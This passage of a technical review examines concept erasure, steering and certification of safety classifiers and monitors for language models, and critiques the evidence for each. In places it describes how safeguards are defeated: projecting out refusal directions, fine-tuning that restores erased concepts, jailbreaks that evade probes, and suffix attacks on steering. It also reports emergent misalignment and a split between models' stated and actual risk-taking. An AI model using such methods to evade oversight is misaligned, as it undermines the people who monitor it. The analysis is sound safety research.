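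The bound relies on the strong assumptions that the number of possible hidden states is finite and that each state occurs with only one value of the concept. Even when both hold, there may be no eraser that reaches the bound. Building a good eraser involves matching the states of one group with those of the other, and finding the best match is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. For two groups, a greedy algorithm gets within 0.53 bits of the best match.

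*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses a projection as its eraser, but chooses which directions to remove by training. Training minimises a measure of the distance between the hidden states' distributions for different values of the concept. This measure is zero only if the distributions coincide, which is a far stronger requirement than equal averages. Because training only approximates this goal, the averages may still differ slightly, so one version of the method applies LEACE first.

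The user sets how many directions to keep. Keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else. For the single number x in the example, a projection can only keep all of x or delete it. Saillenfest and Lemberger chose projection because it preserves the distances between hidden states along the remaining directions, but this rules out solutions such as keeping only the sign of x.

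Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, drop that restriction and train two networks together. An encoder turns the hidden state x into an erased version z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the true value c of the concept. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between z and c. If the decoder needs c to recover x, the encoder can leave c out of z without losing anything else.

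The theorem assumes that the hidden state x is a combination of the concept c and a remainder independent of c, and that both can be recovered from x. It covers the ideal case, where reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c. Then no classifier can recover the concept from z, and no other representation computed from x and independent of c retains more information about x. The sign of x is again a solution, since the encoder can output the sign and the decoder can multiply it by 1 or 3, depending on the concept.

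Simai and colleagues say that the guarantee applies to representations that meet these conditions, and that training on a finite sample may not produce them. The theorem assumes the independence that makes the concept unrecoverable, so developers still have to test for it. On the biographies, a classifier trained on the erased BERT states guessed gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance for this dataset, while another identified profession with about 74% accuracy. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was only 56% and 61% for the unsupervised and supervised versions of the best earlier method. With hidden states from a LLaMA model, gender accuracy was still about 63% in the result the researchers highlight. These are good results, but a better classifier might recover more information about gender.

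The same decoder can change a concept instead of removing it. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers shifted each hidden state from "toxic" towards "non-toxic" as the model wrote continuations of offensive prompts. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074 at the mildest reported setting and to 0.018 at the strongest. The strongest setting also made the text much less natural, as measured by the original model.

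Complete erasure would be enough for some safety claims but not for others. Erasing gender would make the output independent of gender, which is close to what the company that screens applicants wants to claim. But if the concept "this request is harmful" were erased from a chatbot, the model would have to treat harmful and harmless requests alike, and might answer both. Arditi and colleagues' projection attack on refusals has this kind of effect.

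### Information held and information used

A model *holds* information about a concept if someone can compute the concept from its hidden states. It *uses* that information if its output depends on it. A model can use only the information it holds, and it may leave much of that unused. Belinkov objects that probes show what information a model holds, not whether the model uses it. Erasure provides better evidence of use because researchers can remove a concept and see whether the output changes.

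*LEACE* reports an experiment that erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model predicted missing words. Erasure had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Earlier studies had found that linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. BERT therefore seems to rely on this information most in a later layer than those where it is most accessible.

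The researchers then erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several larger models. They fitted the erasers in order from the first layer, because each erasure changes the hidden states that later layers receive. The table gives the models' error in predicting text, in bits per byte, so lower is better. SAL is another erasure method that guarantees linear guardedness.

| Model | No change | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Guessing from word frequency alone |
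|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models relied on something that LEACE and SAL removed. But SAL did far more damage than LEACE, although both methods have the same guarantee. The researchers conclude that SAL also removes other useful information, and that with SAL alone they would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech. LEACE may also remove some other useful information, and its guarantee does not rule this out.

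### Keeping a persona out of training

These experiments concern fairness and grammar, but Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used projection against a recognised safety problem. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a chatbot fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. This *emergent misalignment* largely disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course.

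Nadaf suspected that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct already represents what kind of person is speaking, and that fine-tuning on bad examples changes this representation. To find it, he had the model process identical replies under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the replies were the same, differences between the hidden states should reflect the described speaker. In the model before any harmful fine-tuning, he found a small set of directions that was largely shared across four fields of advice.

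He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in a narrow field and projected these directions out of the hidden states throughout training. A second language model scored the answers, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned. Without the projection, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned, and with it none were.

| What Nadaf did with the persona directions | Result | Control |
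|---|---|---|
| Removed them from the hidden states during fine-tuning | 0.0% of answers misaligned | 27.5% with random directions removed |
| Removed them from the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Removed them from a fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered | misalignment fell by 36.0% | rose by 1.6% with random directions removed |
| Added them to the original model's hidden states while it answered | up to 45.4% misaligned | no misalignment with a random vector |

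The algebra guarantees a zero component along whichever directions are removed, so it can't explain why misalignment was 0.0% after removing the persona directions and 27.5% after removing random ones. Nadaf found this difference by generating answers and scoring them. Projecting the weight updates, which resembles a null-space constraint, was just as exact but had almost no effect.

Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so Nadaf counts each question, rather than each answer, as one observation. None of the 83 questions produced a misaligned answer after the projected fine-tuning. If they were a random sample of such questions, the zero-failure bound would give 95% confidence that at most about 3.5% of such questions would produce a misaligned answer in a similar test.

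The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice in its training data, and its score for following that advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. That score came from the same alignment ratings, so it was not an independent measurement. The projection may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, and if so, it would be wrong to call it a targeted removal of misalignment. Harmless fine-tuning still worked under the same projection, but Nadaf did not test general ability or role-play on the projected model.

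The random control matched the persona directions in number but not in how much of the hidden states' activity they carry, so removing any directions that carry as much activity might also have helped. The persona directions also overlapped considerably with a direction associated with the model's normal role as an assistant, but the projection still reduced misalignment to 0.0% when Nadaf excluded the overlap. These results all come from one model and one fine-tuning method.

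Nadaf's most informative result for erasure comes from a model that had already been fine-tuned. Removing the persona directions while the model answered eliminated only about a third of the misalignment (36.0%, 95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%). The model still gave some misaligned answers even though the component was exactly zero wherever he applied the projection. Nadaf cannot say whether the remaining misalignment came through other directions or whether the operation was weaker at that stage.

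Adding the directions to the original model at increasing strengths produced misaligned answers 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time, and almost all of those answers were coherent. So these directions can cause misalignment, and it apparently doesn't develop without them during this kind of training. But a model that is already misaligned does not depend on them alone.

### What a model reports and what it does

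A developer could also remove the wrong directions by relying on a model's descriptions of itself to choose them. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models personality and risk questionnaires and two games in which a player can continue for a larger reward at the risk of losing it. They then added vectors to the hidden states and measured the effects on both the questionnaire answers and the behavior in the games.

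Vectors built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed its play in none of the game comparisons. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games changed its play in all 16 comparisons, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Vectors built from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game seemed to affect both. But after the researchers removed shortcuts from these vectors, such as a preference for larger numbers, only 32% of the effect on play remained.

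The vectors that changed play were nearly perpendicular to those that changed questionnaire answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues projected the questionnaire directions out of the play vectors, the play vectors kept 92% to 97% of their effect. In the reverse test, vectors built from task instructions kept their full effect on the questionnaires (102%). A developer who identified "willingness to take risks" from a model's self-description and removed it from the hidden states could therefore leave the model's actual risk-taking largely unchanged. The researchers did not test this directly, because in these tests they edited the added vectors, not the hidden states.

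Vectors at right angles can still depend on the same later computation, so a small overlap between two vectors does not show that the model processes them separately. When Kocielnik and colleagues deleted sets of directions from the hidden states themselves, at every layer and token, the steering effects fell much further. For example, the vectors built from the model's own choices kept only 40% of their effect on play.

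The researchers also combined a vector for play with one for questionnaire answers, giving the two opposite signs. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions. In such cases, a questionnaire would be a misleading way to check whether an erasure had worked.

### Whether erased concepts return

Anyone who can retrain a model may be able to restore an erased concept. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested this on text-to-image models. They used two erasure methods that edit the weights so that prompts about a chosen concept no longer produce it, then lightly fine-tuned the edited models. One attack taught the model to associate a rare word with a few images of the erased concept, and the other reversed the training objective of one of the erasure methods. Erased concepts often returned with substantial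 visual fidelity.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppress concepts without removing them. The attack with example images is weaker evidence for this, because the model may have learned some of the concept anew from those images. A comparison with a model that had never encountered the concept would help distinguish relearning from recovery. But the difference may not matter to someone who releases the weights of an erased model, since the model can produce the concept again either way.

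These methods edit weights and do not insert a projection, so no theorem about hidden states covered them. Retraining cannot undo a projection that stays in the network, but it can undo linear guardedness. If retraining changes the earlier layers, it also changes the distribution of hidden states, and the averages that the eraser made equal can differ again. The later layers can also learn to use what is left, as the retrained profession classifier did. *LEACE* leaves open whether training under a permanent constraint would lead a network to represent the concept nonlinearly.

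There is evidence that networks can get around weaker constraints. Nadaf cites two studies. In one, by Chen and colleagues, a penalty on a trait's direction failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions during training. In the other, by Drake and Eberstadt, subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51% in a smaller model. They suggest that subtraction pushed the component along that direction below zero and that training compensated for this. Nadaf's projection holds the component at zero, and it kept its effect when he trained for a second pass through the data.

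Nadaf also proposes a way to tell removal from suppression. He edited the weights of a fine-tuned model to clear the persona directions from the matrices that write to the hidden state, then injected those directions at increasing strength. If the edit had removed the disposition, the edited model should have needed a stronger injection than the unedited one to start favouring misaligned answers, but both started at the same strength. When he extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had cleared.

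## Whether a region of hidden states captures what is harmful

Erasure removes a concept from the hidden states. Engineers can instead leave the states unchanged, draw a boundary around the states that known harmful prompts produce, and try to prove that the network responds correctly to every state inside it. Such a proof applies to harmful prompts in general only if their hidden states fall inside the boundary. This requirement is the coverage condition.

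In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues object that safety claims for *guardrail classifiers*, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, rest on red-teaming alone. These classifiers are filters around a chatbot, and the researchers tried to prove that a classifier flags everything in a region of hidden states that represents harm.

### From sentences to hidden states

A certificate for an image usually covers all small changes to that image. This approach has no counterpart for text, because no sentence lies halfway between "how to make bread" and "how to make a bomb", and changing one word can matter more than rewording the whole sentence. Kezins and colleagues add that existing verification programs don't work for transformers, because approximation errors build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

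Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, had already moved verification from sentences to *embeddings*, vectors that represent whole sentences. One of their examples is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine whenever a user asks, however the user phrases the question. Most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, so a verified region may contain hardly any sentences. Casadio and colleagues call this the *embedding gap*. In their experiments, larger regions contained more new sentences but were harder to verify. Regions drawn around several rewordings of a sentence were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than balls of a fixed radius.

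A region can also contain vectors for sentences that don't belong in it. A language model asked to rephrase a question about whether the chatbot was human produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If the vector for that sentence lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

Kezins and colleagues adapted this group's way of drawing regions, but they cut the network later, at the last hidden state before the classifier's final layer, so only that one simple layer is left to verify. This hidden state is a single vector that summarises the whole prompt, and prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. In the earlier notation, E is the entire transformer and g is the final layer.

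### The certificate for a box

The final layer computes a weighted sum z = w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the *sigmoid* function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the classifier flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold τ. A box is the set of all vectors whose i-th coordinate lies between limits lᵢ and uᵢ, for every i. To certify the box, engineers must find the lowest score inside it.

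Since σ rises with z, the score is lowest where z is lowest. The sum z has one term wᵢhᵢ for each coordinate, and inside a box each coordinate can move without affecting the others, so engineers can minimise each term separately. If wᵢ is positive, the term is smallest at lᵢ, and if wᵢ is negative, it is smallest at uᵢ. In both cases the smallest value is min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ), and so

lowest score = σ(Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b).

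If the lowest score in the box is above τ, the classifier flags every state in the box. If not, the corner with that score is a counterexample. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates.

Let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, so z = 2h₁ − h₂, and let the box be [1, 2] × [0, 1]. In this box, 2h₁ is at least 2 and −h₂ is at least −1, so z is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals 1. The lowest score is therefore σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The box passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.8, with (1, 1) as the counterexample.

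A box with sides parallel to the axes fits badly if the harmful states lie along a diagonal. Kezins and colleagues therefore rotate the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the harmful states vary most, and rotate w the same way. This leaves w·h unchanged, so the certificate stays exact. They also try sorting the harmful states into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each.

### Three classifiers, no certified box

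Kezins and colleagues trained three guardrail classifiers, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They defined harm as toxicity and drew the boxes around the hidden states of 10,000 harmful records from Toxigen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. To check separately how well such boxes represent harm, they drew boxes using 9,900 of these records and tested them on the other 100 and on 100 benign records.

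Each classifier has two thresholds. The "optimal" threshold gives the best balance between missed harm and false alarms on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign records. The "pessimistic" one is low enough to catch all 100 harmful test records. The table gives results at the optimal threshold. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random harmful record a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

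| Classifier | AUC | Threshold | Harmful records caught | Benign records flagged | Boxes | Gaussian-mixture coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | all failed | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | all failed | 80% |
| BERT | 0.96 | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | all failed | 55% |

The boxes also failed at the pessimistic threshold, whether there was one box or several. The researchers conclude that each classifier has "safety holes" and that none gives a deterministic guarantee over the region of harm.

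### What the failures show

The classifiers missed some of the records used to build the boxes. Among the 10,000 harmful records, the lowest score was 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below even the pessimistic thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. A single box around all 10,000 states contains the lowest-scoring state, so it has to fail. Anyone could have predicted this from the classifiers' scores without drawing a box.

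Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as evidence that the failures are real and do not come from the shape of the box. The scores do show that the classifiers miss harmful records, but the certificate adds nothing to that evidence. With several boxes, the lowest scores alone do not show whether a given box contains a missed record, because the clustering method can leave unusual records out of every box.

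A box can also fail when the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the states (1, 0) and (2, 1). With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, their scores are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(3) = 0.95, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 flags both. The smallest box around them is [1, 2] × [0, 1], the same box as before, and it fails at 0.8 because the corner (1, 1), which neither prompt produces, scores only σ(1) = 0.73.

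Such corners become more extreme as the number of coordinates grows, and Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096. Suppose for simplicity that each coordinate lies a distance r above or below its average, with equal probability and independently of the others, and that every weight has size a. A typical state's z then differs from the average by about √4096 × ar = 64ar, but at the worst corner z is 4096ar below the average. The certificate therefore requires the classifier to flag a point whose z is about 64 times as far from the average as a typical state's.

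The *convex hull* of the sampled states, which consists of all their weighted averages, is a tighter region that would avoid these corners. Casadio and colleagues consider it the ideal shape but too computationally demanding in many dimensions. With a linear final layer, though, engineers can verify the hull without computing it, just by running the classifier on the samples. The z of a weighted average of states is the same weighted average of their z values, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The hull therefore passes exactly when the classifier flags every sampled prompt.

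### What a pass would have covered

If Llama's single box had passed, the guarantee would still have been narrow. The box was drawn around 9,900 harmful records but contained only 23% of the 100 held-back harmful records from the same dataset. In the error sum, t and b would be zero for records like these but c would be about 77%, so the proof alone would have allowed the classifier to miss up to 77% of them. In the ordinary test, the Llama classifier caught all 100, which supports a miss rate below about 3%, though this figure is somewhat too favourable because the researchers chose the threshold on the same records.

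Kezins and colleagues explain the 23% by the way Llama represents harm, which they think is spread over a vast and dispersed region. However, the number of coordinates may explain much of it. If the new record comes from the same distribution as the 9,900, each of the 9,901 records is equally likely to have the largest value of a given coordinate. The new one therefore exceeds the previous maximum with probability 1/9,901, and it falls below the previous minimum with the same probability. To be inside the box, it has to stay within the range for every coordinate. If the coordinates are independent, the probability of this for Llama is

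(1 − 2/9,901)⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 44%.

The hidden states of the smallest GPT-2 model have only 768 coordinates (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*). For 768 coordinates, the same formula gives 86%, and GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new harmful records. Fitting the axes to the same sample probably lowered Llama's share further, because new states tend to vary more than the sampled ones along directions in which the sample happens to vary least.

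A larger sample would help, but it would have to be very large. *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021), a paper on control systems, uses a general result about regions fitted to random samples. If engineers fit m numbers to K samples, then with confidence 1 − β the region misses at most a share

ε = (2/K)(ln(1/β) + m)

of new cases from the same distribution. A box with fixed axes has two limits per coordinate, so m = 8,192 for Llama. At 95% confidence, 9,900 samples give an ε above 1, which is no guarantee at all. Getting ε down to 1% takes about 1.6 million samples.

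Dividing the harmful states among several boxes raised the share of new harmful records that Llama's boxes contained to at most 28%, but the boxes also contained more benign records. GPT-2's single box also contained many benign records. If that box had passed, the result would have proved that the classifier flags everything inside it, including harmless text that it should not flag.

The final layer was also the part of the classifier that least needed a proof. It flags exactly those states for which w·h + b is above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and anyone with the weights can write down that rule. It is harder to predict whether the encoder will put the next harmful prompt on the flagged side of this boundary, and the certificate provides no evidence about that. A monitor like the one for Cheng and colleagues' steering network would add little here, because the classifier already computes a score for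 every prompt it receives.

### Coverage under a fitted distribution

Kezins and colleagues' second kind of region has no sharp boundary. A *Gaussian mixture* describes the harmful states as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre μ and its own covariance matrix Σ, which describes the cloud's spread. Because z is a linear function of the hidden state, each cloud gives a normal distribution of z with mean m = w·μ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw. The share of the cloud that the classifier flags is therefore

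Φ((m − ln(τ/(1 − τ))) / s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The coverage of the whole mixture is the weighted average of these shares.

Suppose the weights are the same as before and a single cloud is centred on the middle of the example box, (1.5, 0.5). Its coordinates are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so m = 2.5 and s² = 4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25. The classifier flags 84% of the cloud at a threshold of 0.8 and 99% at 0.5. A mixture therefore gives the proportion flagged in cases where a box simply fails.

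These shares are exact for the mixture, but the mixture is only a model fitted to the data, and its results are hard to reconcile with the ordinary test. Llama's coverage was 80%, yet the classifier caught all 100 harmful test records. If it caught only 80% of harmful records in general, the chance of a perfect score would be about 2 in 10 billion. BERT's coverage was 55%, but its classifier caught 86% of the harmful test records. GPT-2 had the highest coverage, although it had the lowest AUC and caught the fewest harmful records. Either the test records differed from the rest, or the mixture describes the hidden states poorly.

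Kezins and colleagues interpret BERT's 55% coverage as a sign that many harmful states lie close to the threshold. At the pessimistic threshold, coverage rises to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2 (Llama's two thresholds are the same). But at those thresholds BERT flags 59 of the 100 benign test records, and GPT-2 flags 83. BERT's 100% is rounded, since the classifier still misses the record that scored 0.070.

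The researchers could have avoided the Gaussian assumption by counting how many of the 10,000 harmful records each classifier flagged. For a random sample of that size, the standard error of the flagged share is at most half a percentage point.

### The case for the method

Kezins and colleagues offer their method as a complement to red-teaming. An auditor can check a box without inventing attacks or changing the classifier, and will get the same answer every time. All the experiments, including training, took about four hours on GPUs. If someone found a region that contained the harmful states and few others, the step from that region to a guarantee would be exact and take little computation.

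They acknowledge most of the difficulties. A kind of harm missing from the sample, such as help with weapons or self-harm, gets no certificate. Boxes fit worse as the number of coordinates grows. Mixtures do too, because a full covariance matrix for Llama would need many more records than they had. Nobody can turn a counterexample back into a prompt, so it is unknown whether any text would produce it. The proof also covers only the final layer.

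Their conclusion that current guardrails lack deterministic guarantees is broader than their experiments support. They tested three classifiers that they trained themselves for one or two passes through the data, and they tested none that a company uses. The failed boxes are therefore not evidence about how Constitutional Classifiers behave.

### How well probes read harm

A certificate over hidden states would be more promising if harmful prompts occupied a distinct part of the space, and several studies suggest that they largely do. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) looked for a single direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 small models. With 100 examples of each kind, he found directions with an average AUC of 0.982. They worked almost as well in models from which others had removed the refusal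 direction with Arditi and colleagues' method, so such a model still represents a request as harmful even though it no longer refuses.

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) also reports that safe and unsafe text separate along one direction, in tests that included 16 languages other than English. Saglam and colleagues trained a small network on the last hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, and it distinguished harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.98, even though some of the prompts were jailbreaks.

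Results on new datasets vary much more. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained ordinary harmfulness probes on one collection of prompts and tested them on others.

| Study | Measure | Similar data | New data |
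|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer, 12 models | AUC | 0.99 | 0.96 on each of two sets of harmful prompts |
| Shah and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | accuracy | 90% | 65% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | accuracy | 99.5% | 29.0% and 41.7% on two sets of harmful prompts |

The results differ partly because the measures differ. AUC depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than benign ones, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold. If all scores are lower on a new dataset, harmful prompts can still rank above benign ones even though most of them fall below the old threshold. The datasets probably matter too. Llorente-Saguer trained on direct instructions and tested on similar requests. One of Wang and colleagues' training sets consisted of forbidden questions, so their probes may have learned to recognize the form of a question.

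Wang and colleagues found good evidence that probes for harmful prompts rely on surface wording as a shortcut. They had a language model replace the harmful part of each prompt but otherwise keep the wording, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified only 20.6% of these harmless prompts correctly in one dataset. Rephrasing them raised its accuracy to 96.0%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to the training data.

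Llorente-Saguer found an even simpler shortcut before his main analysis. All the harmful prompts in his training source ended with a full stop and hardly any of the benign ones did, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUC above 0.99. He removed this cue. His directions also performed well on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so they probably did not depend only on alarming words.

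In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on datasets left out of training. They cite earlier work by Fomin in which AUC was 8 to 16 points lower on such datasets than on familiar ones. To improve transfer, they appended an instruction to classify the user's message and read the hidden state after it. This raised AUC on new datasets by up to about four points on average, depending on the model. On two of their three models, the meaningless labels A and B worked as well in the instruction as "malicious" and "benign". They do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

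### Accurate reading and complete coverage

Even a probe that transfers well can miss many harmful prompts. When Llorente-Saguer allowed false alarms on 1% of benign prompts, his best directions caught 79.7% of the harmful ones on average, despite an AUC of 0.982. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.94 on the same data and caught only 30%. A high AUC doesn't establish the coverage condition, because it measures average performance and the condition concerns every harmful prompt. An attacker will look for the prompts that are missed.

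Those exceptions follow a pattern. Saglam and colleagues found that the hidden states of harmful jailbreaks overlap with those of harmless prompts written in a similar style, such as fictional scenarios. A region drawn around the jailbreaks will therefore include some of the harmless prompts, and excluding the overlap would leave some jailbreaks outside the region.

High-dimensional data can also look more orderly than they are. When there are fewer samples than dimensions, a flat boundary can normally separate two groups of samples perfectly, even if the labels are arbitrary. Saglam and colleagues left out two of their scientific topics for this reason. So a perfect split of a few thousand prompts in a 4,096-dimensional space shows very little until someone tests the boundary on new prompts.

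There may not be a single region that captures what is harmful. Llorente-Saguer compared two common ways of condensing a prompt's hidden states into one vector. One takes the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens, and the other uses only the last token. The two gave harm directions about 73° apart at the same layer, and both detected harmful prompts well. Projecting out the last-token direction barely affected detection with the other method. He concludes that a probe finds a direction that suits one way of reading the model.

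Further training can also move the harmful states. After Gemma-3's instruction training, the direction from the base model caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted direction. A certificate for the old region would still have been mathematically correct, but many harmful prompts would no longer have produced states inside that region. Llorente-Saguer used only single, cleanly formatted English prompts, and he expects that his directions are most likely to fail on adversarial input.

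## Whether keeping hidden states in a safe region keeps the text safe

Engineers can also control the model while it writes by checking the hidden state at every token and moving it into a region they consider safe whenever it falls outside. If the correction always works, coverage is no longer a problem at the edited layer, because the state ends up inside the region even for a prompt that nobody anticipated. The error sum t + c + b then reduces to b, the probability that a state inside the region still leads to harmful text.

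Methods of this kind published between 2024 and 2026 use increasingly flexible boundaries. LiSeCo uses one flat boundary, SaP combines several, and BarrierSteer allows curved ones. Each method trains a classifier on labelled text to learn the boundary and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

### A flat boundary

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, introduced LiSeCo and tested it on toxic language. They trained a linear probe for each layer on online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. From a hidden state x, the probe computes

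P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^(w·x)),

where w points towards non-toxic text. The user picks a threshold p, and the allowed region contains every state with P(toxic) ≤ p. This is the same as w·x ≥ ln(1/p − 1), which describes one side of a flat boundary.

If a state is on the wrong side, LiSeCo adds the vector

θ = (ln(1/p − 1) − w·x) / ‖w‖² · w.

Then w·(x + θ) = w·x + ln(1/p − 1) − w·x = ln(1/p − 1), so the new state lies exactly on the boundary. Since θ is perpendicular to the boundary, no shorter correction would reach it. The formula resembles projection, which always sets w·x to zero, but LiSeCo sets w·x to a chosen value and only when necessary.

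Let w = (3, 4) and p = 0.1, so that ln(1/p − 1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. For the state (−1, 0), w·x = −3, and the probe's estimated probability of toxicity is 95%. The correction is (2.2 + 3)/25 × (3, 4) ≈ (0.62, 0.83), which has length 1.04 and lowers the estimate to 10%.

This result is exact for every vector at every layer. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the correction is "guaranteed (in probability)" to steer the output into the allowed region. But this probability is the probe's score, not the share of replies that are toxic. The two agree only if the probe's scores match how often the text turns out toxic, including for edited states. The probe was trained only on unedited states, so its training provides no evidence about edited ones.

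Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso tested how well the probes' scores match the toxicity of the text. On comments held back from training, the probes were 86% to 90% accurate on average. They then took prompts that the models would normally have continued with toxic text (25 for Llama-3-8B and 37 each for Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) and had a separate classifier judge the steered continuations. The probe scores stayed below p, as the theorem requires. Lowering p also reduced the share of toxic continuations, and for Llama at p = 0.01 the result was about as good as with instruction training.

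However, p was an upper limit on the share of toxic text only for Mistral. The correlation between the probes' scores and the separate classifier's was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, where it was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that their probes had learned only an approximation of toxicity, and acknowledge that the quality of the probes limits how well the method works.

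### Several boundaries at once

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, proposed SaP, short for Safety Polytope. A *polytope* is a region where several linear inequalities hold at the same time. SaP passes the hidden state through a small learned encoder to get a list of features f, and the safe region is the set where

φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

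In two dimensions, the inequalities f₁ ≤ 2, f₂ ≤ 3 and f₁ + f₂ ≤ 4 define a safe region. The point (2, 3) satisfies the first two but not the third, so it lies outside. Training requires safe examples to satisfy every constraint and unsafe ones to violate at least one. Some of SaP's constraints came to specialise in subjects such as kidnapping or bullying, even though the training labels were only "safe" and "unsafe".

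The idea comes from a theorem by Lindner and colleagues about decision problems in which certain quantities must stay within set limits. If several strategies are known to be safe, and each quantity is a weighted sum of known features, then any mixture of those strategies is also safe. Computing the region that contains all such mixtures is infeasible with thousands of coordinates, so SaP instead trains a classifier to separate safe examples from unsafe ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every state the classifier accepts is safe, because the classifier also accepts states unlike any of the safe examples.

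When a state lies outside the polytope, SaP looks for a nearby state inside it. There is no formula for this, so the method takes 100 small steps that balance the distance moved against the remaining violations. The search may end while the state is still outside, so SaP doesn't guarantee even that the hidden state will be in the polytope.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that predictions inside the polytope "are therefore safe", which assumes the behaviour condition holds. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on SaP, describes the same test more carefully, saying that an example inside the polytope is "classified as safe". Later in their paper, Chen and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work and note that the relevant theory depends on assumptions that are hard to verify.

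One of their comparisons shows why the behaviour condition needs its own evidence. They replaced the polytope with an ordinary neural classifier and steered in the same way. On Llama2-7B, the classifier was more accurate at telling safe from unsafe states (97.3% against 91.2%). But an attack that appends characters to the request succeeded 30% of the time against the undefended model, 27.1% with the classifier and 0.4% with the polytope. On Ministral-8B, steering with the classifier raised the success rate of another automated attack from 48.3% to 74.3%.

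So a classifier can recognise unsafe states well and still be a poor guide for changing them into safe ones. These results don't show whether the 100 steps failed to reach the classifier's safe side or whether states on that side still produced harmful text.

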